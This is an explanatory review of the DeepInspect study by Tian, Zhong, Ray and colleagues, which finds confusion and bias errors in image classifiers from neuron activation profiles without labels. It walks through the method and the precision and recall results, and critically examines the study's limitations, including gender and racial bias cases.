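# Baishakhi Ray's research on confusion and bias errors in image classifiers

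## What the study looks for, and how it tests without labels

Confusion errors and bias errors are mistakes that an image classifier makes about whole categories of images rather than single images. Baishakhi Ray, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and four co-authors built a tool called DeepInspect to find them. They describe it in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* ("DNN" stands for deep neural network; Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2020. DeepInspect doesn't need labels for the images. It records a trained classifier's internal activity as images pass through it, then lists the pairs of categories that the classifier probably mixes up or treats unequally.

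An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, or classes, such as "dog" or "woman". The classifiers in this study are neural networks, which consist of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and sends on a single number, its activation. The first layer takes in pixels, and the last produces a score for each class. To train the network, developers give it a large set of images that people have labeled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores mostly agree with the labels.

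A single-label classifier gives each image one class, while a multi-label classifier lists every class it finds, such as car, person, traffic light and bicycle in a street scene. A single-label model makes a mistake when it picks the wrong class, such as "violin" for a cello. A multi-label model can also add a class that isn't there, as when it lists a mouse in a picture that has only a keyboard.

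### Errors in one picture and errors in a class

Before this study, researchers who tested neural networks mostly looked for individual images that a network misclassified. *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, the doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, Tian (2021), gives an example. A well-trained network recognized a bird in an upright photograph, but labeled it "airplane" after a rotation of 6 degrees, "cat" after 24 degrees, and "dog" after 9 degrees the other way. The network still recognized the bird in another photograph after all the same rotations, so the problem was with the first photograph rather than with birds in general.

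Errors that affect a class are more systematic. If a network has never properly learned to tell cats from dogs, it is more likely to misclassify any picture of a cat, though it will still get many of them right. Rotating the camera won't help, because the cause is in the training data or the design of the network.

Tian and colleagues gathered six publicly reported failures and sorted them into two types. A confusion error is a pair of classes that the model mixes up much more often than other pairs. A bias error is a pair of classes whose error rates involving third classes differ much more than those of other pairs. If a surfboard in the picture makes a model worse at recognizing women than at recognizing men, that counts toward a bias error for the pair "man" and "woman".

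The best-known of the six is from 2015, when Google Photos tagged a Black couple as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Eight years later, neither Google's app nor Apple's could find gorillas. The New York Times, in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), attributed this to the companies' fear of repeating the mistake.

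Another entry in the list, "Google Photo confuses skier and mountain", is a poor fit. Quartz reported in *Google Photos tried to fix this ski photo* that Alex Harker took three pictures while skiing in Banff, and the app spliced them into a panorama in which his friend's giant head looms behind the trees. PetaPixel also blamed the panorama stitching in *Google Photos’ AI Panorama Failed in the Best Way* (2018). Neither outlet mentions a classifier that had to choose between "skier" and "mountain". Tian and colleagues use the skier twice in their introduction, first to illustrate an error on an individual image and then, a paragraph later, to illustrate confusion between classes.

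The bias cases are better documented. TIME reported in *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* (2010) that a Nikon camera flashed the message "Did someone blink?" whenever Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, and her brother took smiling portraits of each other, though no one had blinked. An eye may be only a few pixels wide once the camera has shrunk the image, so a blink detector tends either to miss half-blinks or to mistake narrow eyes for blinks. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that models are biased toward predicting women in scenes of shopping, cooking and washing. Vicente Ordonez co-wrote both that paper and the DeepInspect study.

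DeepInspect could not have caught several of these failures. It compares only classes that the model can output, and the gender classifiers did not output skin color, nor did the Nikon output ethnicity. A "female" class includes women of every skin color, so averaging over the class hides errors that affect only some of them. The same problem arises in the gorilla case if the model has one class for all people. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that the tool cannot test brown cows against black ones if the training images are labeled only "cow". Their list is a better argument for testing whole groups of images than for using this particular tool.

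### The authors and Ray's grant

Yuchi Tian and Ziyuan Zhong, both at Columbia, are equal first authors. Ordonez, of the University of Virginia, and Gail Kaiser, of Columbia, are listed next. Ray is the last author, and Tian thanks her in his thesis as his doctoral adviser. The conference program, ICSE (2020), lists the talk for 11 July 2020 and marks the study's code as available and reusable.

A year earlier, Ray had won a US National Science Foundation CAREER award, which supports early-career researchers, for a project on systematically testing deep learning software. Young (2019), in *Computer Science Professor Baishakhi Ray Wins NSF Career Award*, puts the award at $530,143 over five years, while Columbia University's *CAREER* project page lists $282,774 for May 2019 to April 2024. Ray aimed to build a framework that developers could use to judge how reliable such software is and detect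 faulty behavior while building and maintaining it. She argued in the announcement that "we should test both the model and the training data", since a network's logic can change drastically when its training data change. She also called such testing an emerging and important problem for software engineers because safety-critical systems now often depend on deep learning.

Chen, Fu and colleagues also used the name DeepInspect for an unrelated tool, presented in *DeepInspect* in 2019. That tool detects trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a network during training.

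### From unlabeled images to activation profiles

Tian and colleagues consider a customer who has obtained a trained classifier and wants to know how far to trust it before using it. The customer has plenty of images from their own operations, but nobody has labeled them. The customer can, however, read the activation of every neuron in the model, which testers call white-box access.

The first step is to run the images through the model and group them by predicted class. Every image the model labels "woman" goes into the "woman" group, even if the label is wrong. With a multi-label model, one image can go into several groups.

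Then the tool notes which neurons fire. A neuron counts as active on an image if its output exceeds 0.5, and as inactive otherwise. For each neuron N and each class C, the tool works out how often N is active:

P(N | C) = (number of images in C on which the output of N exceeds 0.5) ÷ (number of images in C)

Tian and colleagues use "neuron" in a slightly unusual sense. They count 26,560 neurons in ResNet-50, a standard network that appears three times in the study, and this is exactly the number of filters in its 53 convolutional layers. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the whole image, so each "neuron" covers the response to one pattern anywhere in the picture.

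In the authors' example, a brown cow activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, and a black cow activates neurons 3, 4 and 5. For the class "cow", neuron 3 has a frequency of 1, and the other four have 0.5 each. These frequencies make up the class's activation profile. The profile carries more detail than an older measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test images activates. Together, the profiles form a matrix with a row for every neuron and a column for every class. For ResNet-50 and a dataset with 80 classes, the matrix is 26,560 by 80.

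The last step compares the columns two at a time. The profile distance between classes a and b (NAPVD in the paper) is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between their profiles:

distance(a, b) = √[ (P(N₁ | a) − P(N₁ | b))² + (P(N₂ | a) − P(N₂ | b))² + … + (P(Nₙ | a) − P(Nₙ | b))² ]

An invented network with only three neurons makes this concrete. Suppose the profiles are as follows.

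| Predicted class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| baby | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| woman | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Neuron 3 fires equally often for all three classes, so it adds nothing to any distance. Between "baby" and "woman" the other two neurons differ by 0.1 each, which gives √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. Between "baby" and "man" they differ by 0.6 and 0.5, which gives √(0.36 + 0.25), or about 0.78. The distance between "man" and "woman" is √(0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.64. "Baby" and "woman" are the closest, so they are the pair to check for confusion errors. The gap between 0.14 and 0.78 may also indicate bias, and DeepInspect measures such gaps with a separate bias score computed from the same distances.

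### Why closeness should predict confusion

The study uses this distance because the later layers of a network receive no information about the picture except the activations that reach them. If babies and women activate nearly the same neurons nearly equally often, those layers have little basis for telling them apart, so the network should confuse the two.

This is plausible but not proven. The distance weights every neuron equally, but the network does not, so the model could separate two classes well despite a tiny distance if they differ in one neuron that strongly affects the output. The frequencies also leave out which neurons fire together. Suppose that in one class, neurons 1 and 2 both fire on half of the images and neither fires on the rest, while in another class, neuron 1 fires on half of the images and neuron 2 on the other half. Both classes have the profile (0.5, 0.5), so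 their distance is zero, yet a later layer could distinguish them every time. Only a test against known errors can show whether real networks behave like this often enough to matter.

Using predicted classes raises another problem. If the model classifies a man as a woman, his image counts toward the "woman" profile, so the tool has to find the model's mistakes using groups that already contain them. Whether this spoils the measure depends on how the misclassified images activate the network's neurons, and an example with three neurons can show either outcome.

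Suppose men make up a fifth of the "woman" group and activate the neurons just as other men do. The "woman" profile then moves a fifth of the way toward "man", to (0.70, 0.38, 0.5), and the distance between the two falls from 0.64 to 0.51. This helps, because the model's confusion of the two now makes the pair look more suspicious. But the distance between "woman" and "baby" also grows, from 0.14 to 0.27, although nothing about the babies has changed.

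Suppose the model labels a fifth of all men as women because they activate the neurons exactly as women do. If images are grouped by their true labels, these men stay in the "man" group and pull its profile toward "woman", giving a distance of 0.51. Grouping by predicted labels moves them to the "woman" group, where they blend in, so the distance is 0.64 and the confusion is hidden.

*ChannelExplorer* (2025) includes a real case of images in the wrong group. Fifty ImageNet pictures labeled "tiger cat" split into two clusters in a network's later layers because one cluster consisted of mislabeled tigers. The tigers kept a pattern of their own, as the men do in the first scenario. But here the human label was wrong, and the network may well have recognized the tigers, so the case provides little evidence about images that a network itself gets wrong. Tian and colleagues do not compare profiles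 from predicted labels with profiles from true ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Confusion is easier to detect in multi-label models in one respect. If the model labels an image of a keyboard as both "keyboard" and "mouse", the image goes into both groups and brings their profiles closer together, as it should. But an image that really contains both objects has the same effect. *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026) traces label confusion both to classes with overlapping features and to contexts that occur together, and a customer cannot tell from a short profile distance alone which is the cause.

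### How the authors checked the reports

DeepInspect runs without labels, but checking its reports requires them. A short distance between "keyboard" and "mouse" suggests that the model may confuse the two, but someone still has to look at pictures of keyboards and see how the model classified them. For a customer, this is much less work than labeling everything, because the list of suspicious pairs shows where to look. To evaluate the tool itself, Tian and colleagues used labeled test images and counted the model's mistakes for every pair of classes.

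DeepInspect is for people who don't have labels throughout. People who do can compare predictions with them directly, as *The Confusion is Real* (2026) does. Its method attaches a simple classifier to the activations of an intermediate layer, compares the classifier's predictions with the true labels, and treats the resulting table of mix-ups as a network of classes.

The researchers tried the tool on eight models and six datasets. All the models date from before 2020, so their scores are out of date. The figures below come from Tian's thesis.

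| Dataset | Type | Classes | Model | Neurons | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | multi-label | 80 | ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 0.73* |
| COCO gender | multi-label | 81 | ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 0.71* |
| imSitu | multi-label | 205,095 | ResNet-34 | 8,448 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | single-label | 100 | CNN | 2,916 | 0.74 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | single-label | 10 | Small CNN | 158 | 0.69 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | single-label | 10 | Large CNN | 1,226 | 0.73 |
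| Robust CIFAR-10 | single-label | 10 | ResNet | 1,410 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet | single-label | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 0.75 |

*Mean average precision; the other scores are accuracies. CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

COCO consists of photographs of everyday objects. The "COCO gender" version has separate labels for men and women, which Zhao and colleagues supplied. Its model is the only one of the eight that Tian and colleagues trained themselves. The labels in imSitu describe who or what plays which role in a scene, and Tian and colleagues kept only the 100 most frequent entities or roles. The three "robust" models were specially trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes to an image that make a network fail. The study includes them to test whether this training also removes errors between classes.

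By default, DeepInspect reports a pair of classes as too close when their profile distance is more than one standard deviation below the mean for that model. For the bias score, it reports pairs more than one standard deviation above the mean. A stricter alternative reports only the 1% of pairs with the most suspicious scores. COCO's 80 classes make 3,160 pairs, so the top 1% is about 31 pairs. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs, so the top 1% is nearly 5,000. CIFAR-10's 10 classes make only 45 pairs, and the authors report no top 1% for that dataset.

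Both cut-offs are relative, and so is the definition of a real error, which is a pair whose measured error is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. A very good model would therefore still have "errors" in its weakest pairs, while a very bad model that confused all pairs equally might have none. The results show whether DeepInspect can find a model's weakest spots, but not whether the model is good enough to use.

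Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the tool reports. If a model has 20 real errors and the tool reports 30 pairs, 15 of which are real errors, precision is 50% and recall is 75%. A longer list usually raises recall and lowers precision. Tian and colleagues also rank all pairs from most to least suspicious and plot the share of real errors found against the share of pairs inspected, to capture the whole trade-off. A larger area under this curve means that someone working down the list finds the errors sooner.

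Recall also depends heavily on the activation threshold, which the study sets at 0.5. On COCO with the default cut-off, DeepInspect found 78% of the real confusion errors at 0.5, 84% at 0.4 and 76% at 0.75, but only 20% at 0.25. The authors attribute the drop to too many neurons counting as active, which makes all the profiles more alike.

These scores are compared with those of two baselines. The random baseline picks pairs blindly, so its precision is roughly the share of all pairs that are real errors. The weight-vector baseline is stronger and is inspired by MODE, a debugging tool for neural networks. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, with one weight for every feature that reaches the layer. Classes with similar lists should be easy to confuse, so the baseline measures distances between the lists and then proceeds as DeepInspect does. Because this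 baseline needs no labels or images, DeepInspect must beat it to justify recording thousands of neurons over a whole set of test images. The weight-vector comparison covers every model except the one for imSitu.

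## Classes that the models confuse

To score DeepInspect's reports, Tian and colleagues measured each model's real confusion between classes differently for single-label and multi-label models.

In a single-label model, confusion means giving one class's name to the other. The measure averages the error rates in the two directions:

confusion(x, y) = ½ × [ P(model answers y | image shows x) + P(model answers x | image shows y) ]

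One of the ImageNet pictures shows several cellos, and the model labeled it "violin". If the model labeled 10% of cello pictures "violin" and 4% of violin pictures "cello", the pair would score 7%.

In a multi-label model, confusion means listing both objects when only one is there:

confusion(x, y) = ½ × [ P(model lists x and y | only x is present) + P(model lists x and y | only y is present) ]

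One COCO photograph shows a keyboard but no mouse, and the model reported both. In a picture of an oven, it also reported a microwave that wasn't there.

Averaging the two directions hides one-sided errors. A model that mistakes x for y 10% of the time, and never mistakes y for x, gets the same score as one that makes each mistake 5% of the time. The direction can matter a great deal. Google Photos would have done much less harm by labeling gorillas as people than it did by labeling people as gorillas.

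On COCO, 178 of the 3,160 class pairs count as real confusion errors because they score more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the model confused every pair a hundred times less often, the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the same 178 pairs would still count as errors.

### Whether short distances go with confusion

Tian and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to test whether shorter profile distances go with more confusion. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). They found −0.55 on COCO and −0.86 on the small robust CIFAR-10 model, both negative, as the method predicts. They report a strong correlation in all eight settings but give figures for only these two, and −0.55 is moderate, not strong.

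On COCO, the profile distance correlates much more strongly with how often two labels appear together in the training images, at 0.96. The authors report this figure as positive, but labels that often appear together should have short distances, so they have presumably dropped a minus sign. They consider the result good news because it means that classes that rarely share a picture have clearly different profiles. There were exceptions, such as cup and chair, which often appear together but still have distinct profiles. The authors attribute this to the many pictures that contain only one of the two.

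The distance may mostly pick out objects that appear together, and models do confuse such objects. *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* describes a ResNet-50, trained on COCO's 20 most common labels, that confused "car" with "truck" more than with any other class. About 60% of the truck pictures also contain a car. But a customer could look for such pairs by counting how often the model lists both labels for the same picture, without examining its neurons. Tian and colleagues did not include this count among their baselines, so it is unclear how much examining the neurons helps for multi-label models.

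This objection doesn't apply to single-label models, which never list two classes for one image. Some separate evidence also links similar internal representations to confusion. *Identifying Confusion Trends* compares a good and a poor version of the same ResNet-50. In the good version, the internal features for "person" were more distinct from one another (0.76 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the label's confusion score was lower (0.09 against 0.26). But the good version was better in most respects, so the comparison doesn't establish that distinctness caused the lower confusion.

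### Precision and recall

The tables give precision and then recall, in percent. The paper states the number of real errors only for COCO, and the other counts follow from its recall figures.

**Default cut-off**

| Dataset or model | Real errors | DeepInspect | Weight-vector baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 178 | 35.0 / 77.5 | 24.8 / 70.8 | 5.6 / 12.4 |
| COCO gender | 168 | 32.7 / 82.7 | 24.8 / 74.4 | 5.2 / 13.1 |
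| CIFAR-100 | 287 | 26.1 / 71.8 | 15.5 / 38.7 | 5.7 / 15.7 |
| Robust CIFAR-10, small | 5 | 40.0 / 80.0 | 42.9 / 60.0 | 10.0 / 20.0 |
| Robust CIFAR-10, large | 5 | 42.9 / 60.0 | 37.5 / 60.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Robust CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5 | 62.5 / 100 | 25.0 / 20.0 | 0 / 0 |
| ImageNet | about 6,500 | 5.4 / 61.7 | 4.9 / 52.7 | 1.3 / 14.8 |
| imSitu | about 290 | 45.3 / 16.5 | not tested | 5.7 / 2.0 |

**Top 1%**

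| Dataset | DeepInspect | Weight-vector baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 100 / 17.4 | 83.9 / 14.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 |
| COCO gender | 100 / 19.0 | 93.8 / 17.9 | 3.1 / 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6 / 13.6 | 44.9 / 7.7 | 4.1 / 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 21.5 / 16.5 | 31.9 / 24.5 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| imSitu | 62.0 / 10.7 | not tested | 4.0 / 0.7 |

On COCO, the default list contains an eighth of all pairs (394) and more than three-quarters of the real errors (138 of 178). The top 1% contains only 31 pairs, all of them real errors. Its recall is 17.4%, the highest possible for a list of that length.

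DeepInspect easily beats random picking. The weight-vector baseline is harder to beat, since 26 of its top 31 pairs on COCO are correct. DeepInspect's advantage is much larger on CIFAR-100, where it finds 39 real errors in the top 1% and the baseline finds 22. Tian also compares the full rankings, and DeepInspect has a larger area under the curve in all seven settings where both methods ran, by 10.2% to 28.2%. The three robust models add little to this comparison because each has only five real errors, so finding one more pair raises recall by 20 points.

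The paper's abstract gives an average precision of 72.6% for confusion errors. It doesn't mention the cut-off, but the number is the mean of the five top-1% results:

(100 + 100 + 79.6 + 21.5 + 62.0) ÷ 5 = 72.6

This average leaves out the three robust models, which have no top-1% results, and counts COCO's two versions separately. The corresponding mean recall is only about 15%. At the default cut-off, mean precision over all eight models is about 36%. The average also doesn't show how much DeepInspect improves on the weight-vector baseline. On the four datasets where both methods have top-1% results, DeepInspect averages 75.3% and the baseline 63.6%.

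The authors also write that the tool identified thousands of confusion errors. The total is 4,557 at the default cut-off, but 4,014 of these come from ImageNet.

### The poor result on ImageNet

For ImageNet, DeepInspect's default list contains 73,971 pairs, of which 69,957 are false alarms. A user would have to check about 18 pairs to find one real error. This precision of 5.4% is about four times what random picking achieves. It is low partly because the cut-off makes the list so long. There are only about 6,500 real errors to find, so even a perfect method could not exceed 8.8% precision on a list of that length.

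The top 1% contains 4,995 pairs, and a perfect method would get every one right. DeepInspect got 1,073 right, while the weight-vector baseline got 1,591.

Tian and colleagues point out that ImageNet has a complex structure and that image classifiers generally do worse on it than on simpler datasets. They argue that this makes the class profiles less accurate, so the distances between them may not reflect confusion correctly. This may explain why both methods did worse on ImageNet than elsewhere, but not why the weight-vector baseline did better than the other method, since both examined the same network.

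One possible reason is that ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as Eskimo dog and Siberian husky. Two dog breeds probably activate most of a network's neurons about equally often and differ in only a few features. A distance that weights all neurons equally could obscure those differences, whereas the weight-vector baseline uses only the last layer, where the network makes its final decision. The study does not test this explanation.

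DeepInspect does better further down the ranking. Its default list contains 586 more real errors than the baseline's but is about 3,600 pairs longer. DeepInspect's area under the curve is also 10.3% better. But few customers will check tens of thousands of pairs, and on the largest dataset in the study, the simpler baseline was better for anyone who can check only the top few thousand.

### How much the activation threshold matters

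These results all use an activation threshold of 0.5. Ray's team also tried other thresholds on COCO and CIFAR-100, and found the results fairly stable between 0.4 and 0.75. At a threshold of 0.25 on COCO, the default list shrank from 394 pairs to 54, which lowered recall to 20% and raised precision to 67%. The ranking was less affected. Precision in the top 1% was 74% at that threshold, compared with 100% at 0.4 and 0.5 and 94% at 0.75.

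Results on CIFAR-100 were less sensitive to the threshold. At every threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, default recall stayed between 66% and 74%, and top-1% precision stayed between 69% and 80%.

So a threshold of 0.5 was a reasonable choice for these two datasets, but the researchers needed labels to know that. A customer without labels would have to trust that the same threshold suits a different network, whose neurons may produce larger or smaller outputs. The paper gives no such comparison for ImageNet, so a badly chosen threshold could be part of the problem there.

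### Confusion in models trained to resist attacks

DeepInspect flagged the same three pairs in all three robust CIFAR-10 models: cat and dog, bird and deer, and automobile and truck. The models come from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018). For each training image, Wong's team calculated an upper limit on how much any sufficiently small change could worsen the network's answer, then adjusted the weights to lower that limit. For some images, the resulting network comes with a proof that no change of the permitted size can alter the label. Tian and colleagues describe the training, not quite accurately, as using adversarial images along with regular ones.

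There was little reason to expect this to stop a network from confusing cats with dogs, because the permitted changes are tiny (2/255 of the full brightness range in one set of models) and a photograph of a cat differs from one of a dog by far more. The protection also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. With the 2/255 limit, Wong and colleagues' single networks misclassified 31% to 39% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

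Tian and colleagues conclude that the errors are tied to the training data, since models with different structures make the same errors. But the three models also have the same training method and the same ten classes, some of which look alike in real life.

The training method is the easiest of these to rule out, at least for cats and dogs. *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Ray co-wrote, examined another CIFAR-10 network, VGG11-BN. That network confused cats and dogs 8.1% of the time, while the rate for the next most confused pair was 2.5%. A shortage of cat or dog pictures relative to other classes can't be the reason either, because every class has the same number of training images. The follow-up suggests that the network confuses the two animals because they share many visual features.

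Results from other datasets support this. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), Qi Tian (not Yuchi Tian), Kuang and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images from six datasets. Under attack, the networks mostly confused classes that look alike, such as the digits 6 and 8. On both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they confused animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles, but almost never a dog with a truck. Since both datasets show the same kinds of confusion, a flaw specific to CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be the cause.

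The confusion between birds and deer is harder to explain this way, since they don't look much alike. Qi Tian's team found that changing an image's background could make the most vulnerable class more robust, so backgrounds may contribute to confusion. If CIFAR-10's birds and deer often appear against similar grass or trees, a network could learn to rely on the background, and the confusion would then come from the training data. None of these studies tested this for birds and deer.

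In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) use a larger sample of models and reach a conclusion similar to the DeepInspect study's. "Cat" was the least robust class in 76% of the 17 robust CIFAR-10 models they examined, which they attribute to "an intrinsic data property rather than a training artifact". The models were trained in various ways, which is good evidence against blaming one training method. But all 17 are for CIFAR-10, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that dataset's pictures from the difficulty of recognizing cats.

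The pictures are certainly part of the difficulty, since they measure only 32 by 32 pixels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 50 for each, and found that people disagreed about some of them too. Training networks on the full spread of human answers, instead of one official label per image, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 83.5% to 84.5%.

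A customer who switches to another network trained on CIFAR-10 should therefore expect at least the cat–dog confusion to recur. The three models were trained on the same images, so comparing them cannot show whether better training data would remove it. Tian and colleagues reduced confusion between some COCO classes by retraining with extra pictures, but those were different classes in much larger photographs.

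## Unequal treatment of classes, including men and women

A model may tell men from women fairly well in general but still label women as men when the picture includes a surfboard. To find such cases without labeled images, DeepInspect compares how close two classes are to a third.

### The bias score

For classes a and b with respect to a third class c, the bias score is the difference between their profile distances to c, divided by the sum of those distances:

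bias(a, b, c) = |distance(c, a) − distance(c, b)| ÷ [distance(c, a) + distance(c, b)]

In the three-neuron example, "baby" is 0.141 from "woman" and 0.781 from "man". The score for man and woman with respect to "baby" is 0.640 ÷ 0.922, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means that the third class is equally far from the other two, and a score near 1 means that it has almost the same profile as one of them.

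Tian and colleagues divide the difference between the two distances by their sum because they expect nearby classes to influence the model's output more. Distances of 0.1 and 0.2 give a score of 0.33, while distances of 1.1 and 1.2 give only 0.04, although both pairs differ by 0.1.

DeepInspect then averages the score over the third classes, of which each pair in COCO has 78. It leaves out any third class whose distances from a and b are both more than one standard deviation above the mean, because if "man" and "woman" are both very far from "toaster", for example, it hardly matters which is farther.

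### Confusion disparity and fairness

Confusion disparity measures the same inequality from the model's actual mistakes, so it requires labels:

disparity(x, y, z) = |confusion(x, z) − confusion(y, z)|

If a model's confusion score is 9% for "woman" and "baby" and 2% for "man" and "baby", the disparity is 7 percentage points. The researchers also average the disparity between each pair of classes over all third classes, and use these averages to decide which pairs are real bias errors.

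The average can hide a large disparity for one object. If the error rates for men and women differed by 25 points with respect to skis and were equal for the other 78 third classes in COCO gender, the average disparity would be only 0.3 points.

Tian and colleagues relate their measure to group fairness, which requires software to treat demographic groups alike. They regard class membership as the sensitive attribute, and want any two classes to be equally confused with every third class. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, describes a stricter and more familiar standard called equalized odds. For software that scores borrowers, it requires men and women who deserve a good score to be equally likely to get one, and men and women who don't deserve one to be equally likely to get one by mistake.

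Confusion disparity only partly compares a model's mistakes on two groups. In a single-label model, half of the measure compares how often the model labels women as babies with how often it labels men as babies. The other half compares how often it labels babies as women with how often it labels them as men. The measure can therefore show a disparity between men and women even if the model makes exactly the same mistakes on pictures of both.

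### How well the score finds bias errors

The bias score agrees fairly well with confusion disparity. On COCO, the Spearman correlation between their averages is 0.76, which is stronger than the correlation of −0.55 between profile distance and confusion. On CIFAR-10, the reported correlation is 0.62, though Tian labels the same plot "CIFAR-100" in his thesis.

The tables again give precision and then recall, in percent. The numbers of real errors follow from the recall figures.

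**Default cut-off**

| Dataset or model | Real errors | DeepInspect | Weight-vector baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 328 | 47.2 / 75.9 | 30.9 / 44.2 | 10.3 / 16.7 |
| COCO gender | 384 | 40.1 / 56.8 | 31.5 / 39.3 | 11.8 / 16.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 815 | 36.3 / 38.0 | 18.0 / 8.5 | 16.5 / 17.2 |
| Robust CIFAR-10, small | 9 | 63.6 / 77.8 | 23.1 / 33.3 | 20.0 / 22.2 |
| Robust CIFAR-10, large | 9 | 46.2 / 66.7 | 36.4 / 88.9 | 20.0 / 26.7 |
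| Robust CIFAR-10, ResNet | 9 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 36.4 / 88.9 | 20.0 / 20.0 |
| ImageNet | about 81,000 | 35.3 / 33.0 | 33.5 / 29.5 | 16.2 / 15.1 |
| imSitu | 568 | 56.7 / 71.8 | not tested | 11.2 / 14.2 |

**Top 1%**

| Dataset | DeepInspect | Weight-vector baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 75.0 / 7.3 | 37.5 / 3.7 | 10.3 / 1.0 |
| COCO gender | 51.5 / 4.4 | 39.4 / 3.4 | 11.8 / 1.0 |
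| CIFAR-100 | 58.0 / 3.6 | 10.0 / 0.6* | 16.5 / 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 65.1 / 4.0 | 47.1 / 2.9 | 16.2 / 1.0 |
| imSitu | 84.3 / 7.6 | not tested | 11.2 / 1.0 |

*The paper gives 0.1, but the baseline found 5 of about 815 errors, which is 0.6%.

The abstract's average precision of 66.8% for bias errors is the mean of DeepInspect's five top-1% results:

(75.0 + 51.5 + 58.0 + 65.1 + 84.3) ÷ 5 = 66.8

The corresponding mean recall is about 5%. At the default cut-off, mean precision for bias errors over all eight models is 49%, compared with 36% for confusion errors. But random picking also finds bias errors more often, because COCO has 328 of them and only 178 confusion errors. DeepInspect's default precision is therefore 4.6 times that of random picking for bias errors and about 6 times for confusion errors.

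DeepInspect compares much more favorably with the weight-vector baseline on bias errors than on confusion errors. On the four datasets where both methods have top-1% results, DeepInspect averages 62.4% precision and the baseline 33.5%. DeepInspect does better even on ImageNet, where the baseline was better at finding the worst confusion errors. Examining the neurons seems to be more worthwhile for finding bias than for finding confusion.

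The baseline had higher recall on two of the robust models, finding eight of the nine real errors in each while DeepInspect found six. It did so by reporting 22 of the 45 possible pairs for each model, compared with DeepInspect's 13 for one and 9 for the other. DeepInspect's full ranking was better on both, with 10.9% and 16.6% more area under the curve.

All these results use an activation threshold of 0.5, which was not the best choice for bias on COCO. Raising it to 0.75 increased default precision from 47.2% to 78.5%, though recall fell from 75.9% to 60.1%. All 32 pairs in the top 1% were real errors at 0.75, up from 24 at 0.5. The authors call accuracy stable between 0.4 and 0.75, but precision varied widely over that range and was only 41% at 0.6.

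Increasing the value from 0.5 to 0.75 made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. At 0.9, the top 1% remained perfect on COCO, but precision on CIFAR-100 fell from 58% to 24%.

### Biases with no social meaning

One of the highest bias scores on ImageNet is for Eskimo dog and rapeseed, a yellow-flowered crop, with respect to Siberian husky. The model confuses the two dogs with each other but doesn't confuse rapeseed with a husky. The authors rightly say that this makes sense. It would be undesirable for a model to confuse rapeseed and Eskimo dogs with huskies equally often.

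Many bias errors may be confusion errors measured in a different way. In a COCO model, Zhong and colleagues measured a confusion score of 0.2381 between "person" and "bus", and a disparity of 0.2366 between "person" and "clock" with respect to "bus". Almost all of this apparent bias comes from the model confusing people with buses. Replacing "clock" with nearly any other class that the model rarely confuses with "bus" would give the same result.

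Tian and colleagues treat bias and confusion as separate types of error because a model can be biased between two classes that it never confuses with each other, such as people and clocks. But fixing the model's confusion between people and buses would also remove that bias, so the same fault can be listed as both a confusion error and a bias error.

The formula for the bias score also tends to give higher scores to pairs that have little in common. The distances from a and b to any third class can't differ by more than the distance between a and b, just as one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. In the three-neuron example, this limit is 0.64, the distance between "man" and "woman". If two classes have similar profiles, their score can be high only for third classes that are also close to them, so the average over all third classes will tend to be low. The average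 is therefore least sensitive to bias between groups that are alike in most respects, such as men and women, and these are the groups that fairness usually concerns.

### Men and women

The researchers chose to examine men and women because of *Men Also Like Shopping*, and they do not report whether the pair was on DeepInspect's list. Zhao's team labeled a COCO picture "man" or "woman" if any of its five captions contained the word, and removed pictures whose captions contained both. The labels therefore record the gender that caption writers perceived, and a picture has no gender label if all five wrote "surfer".

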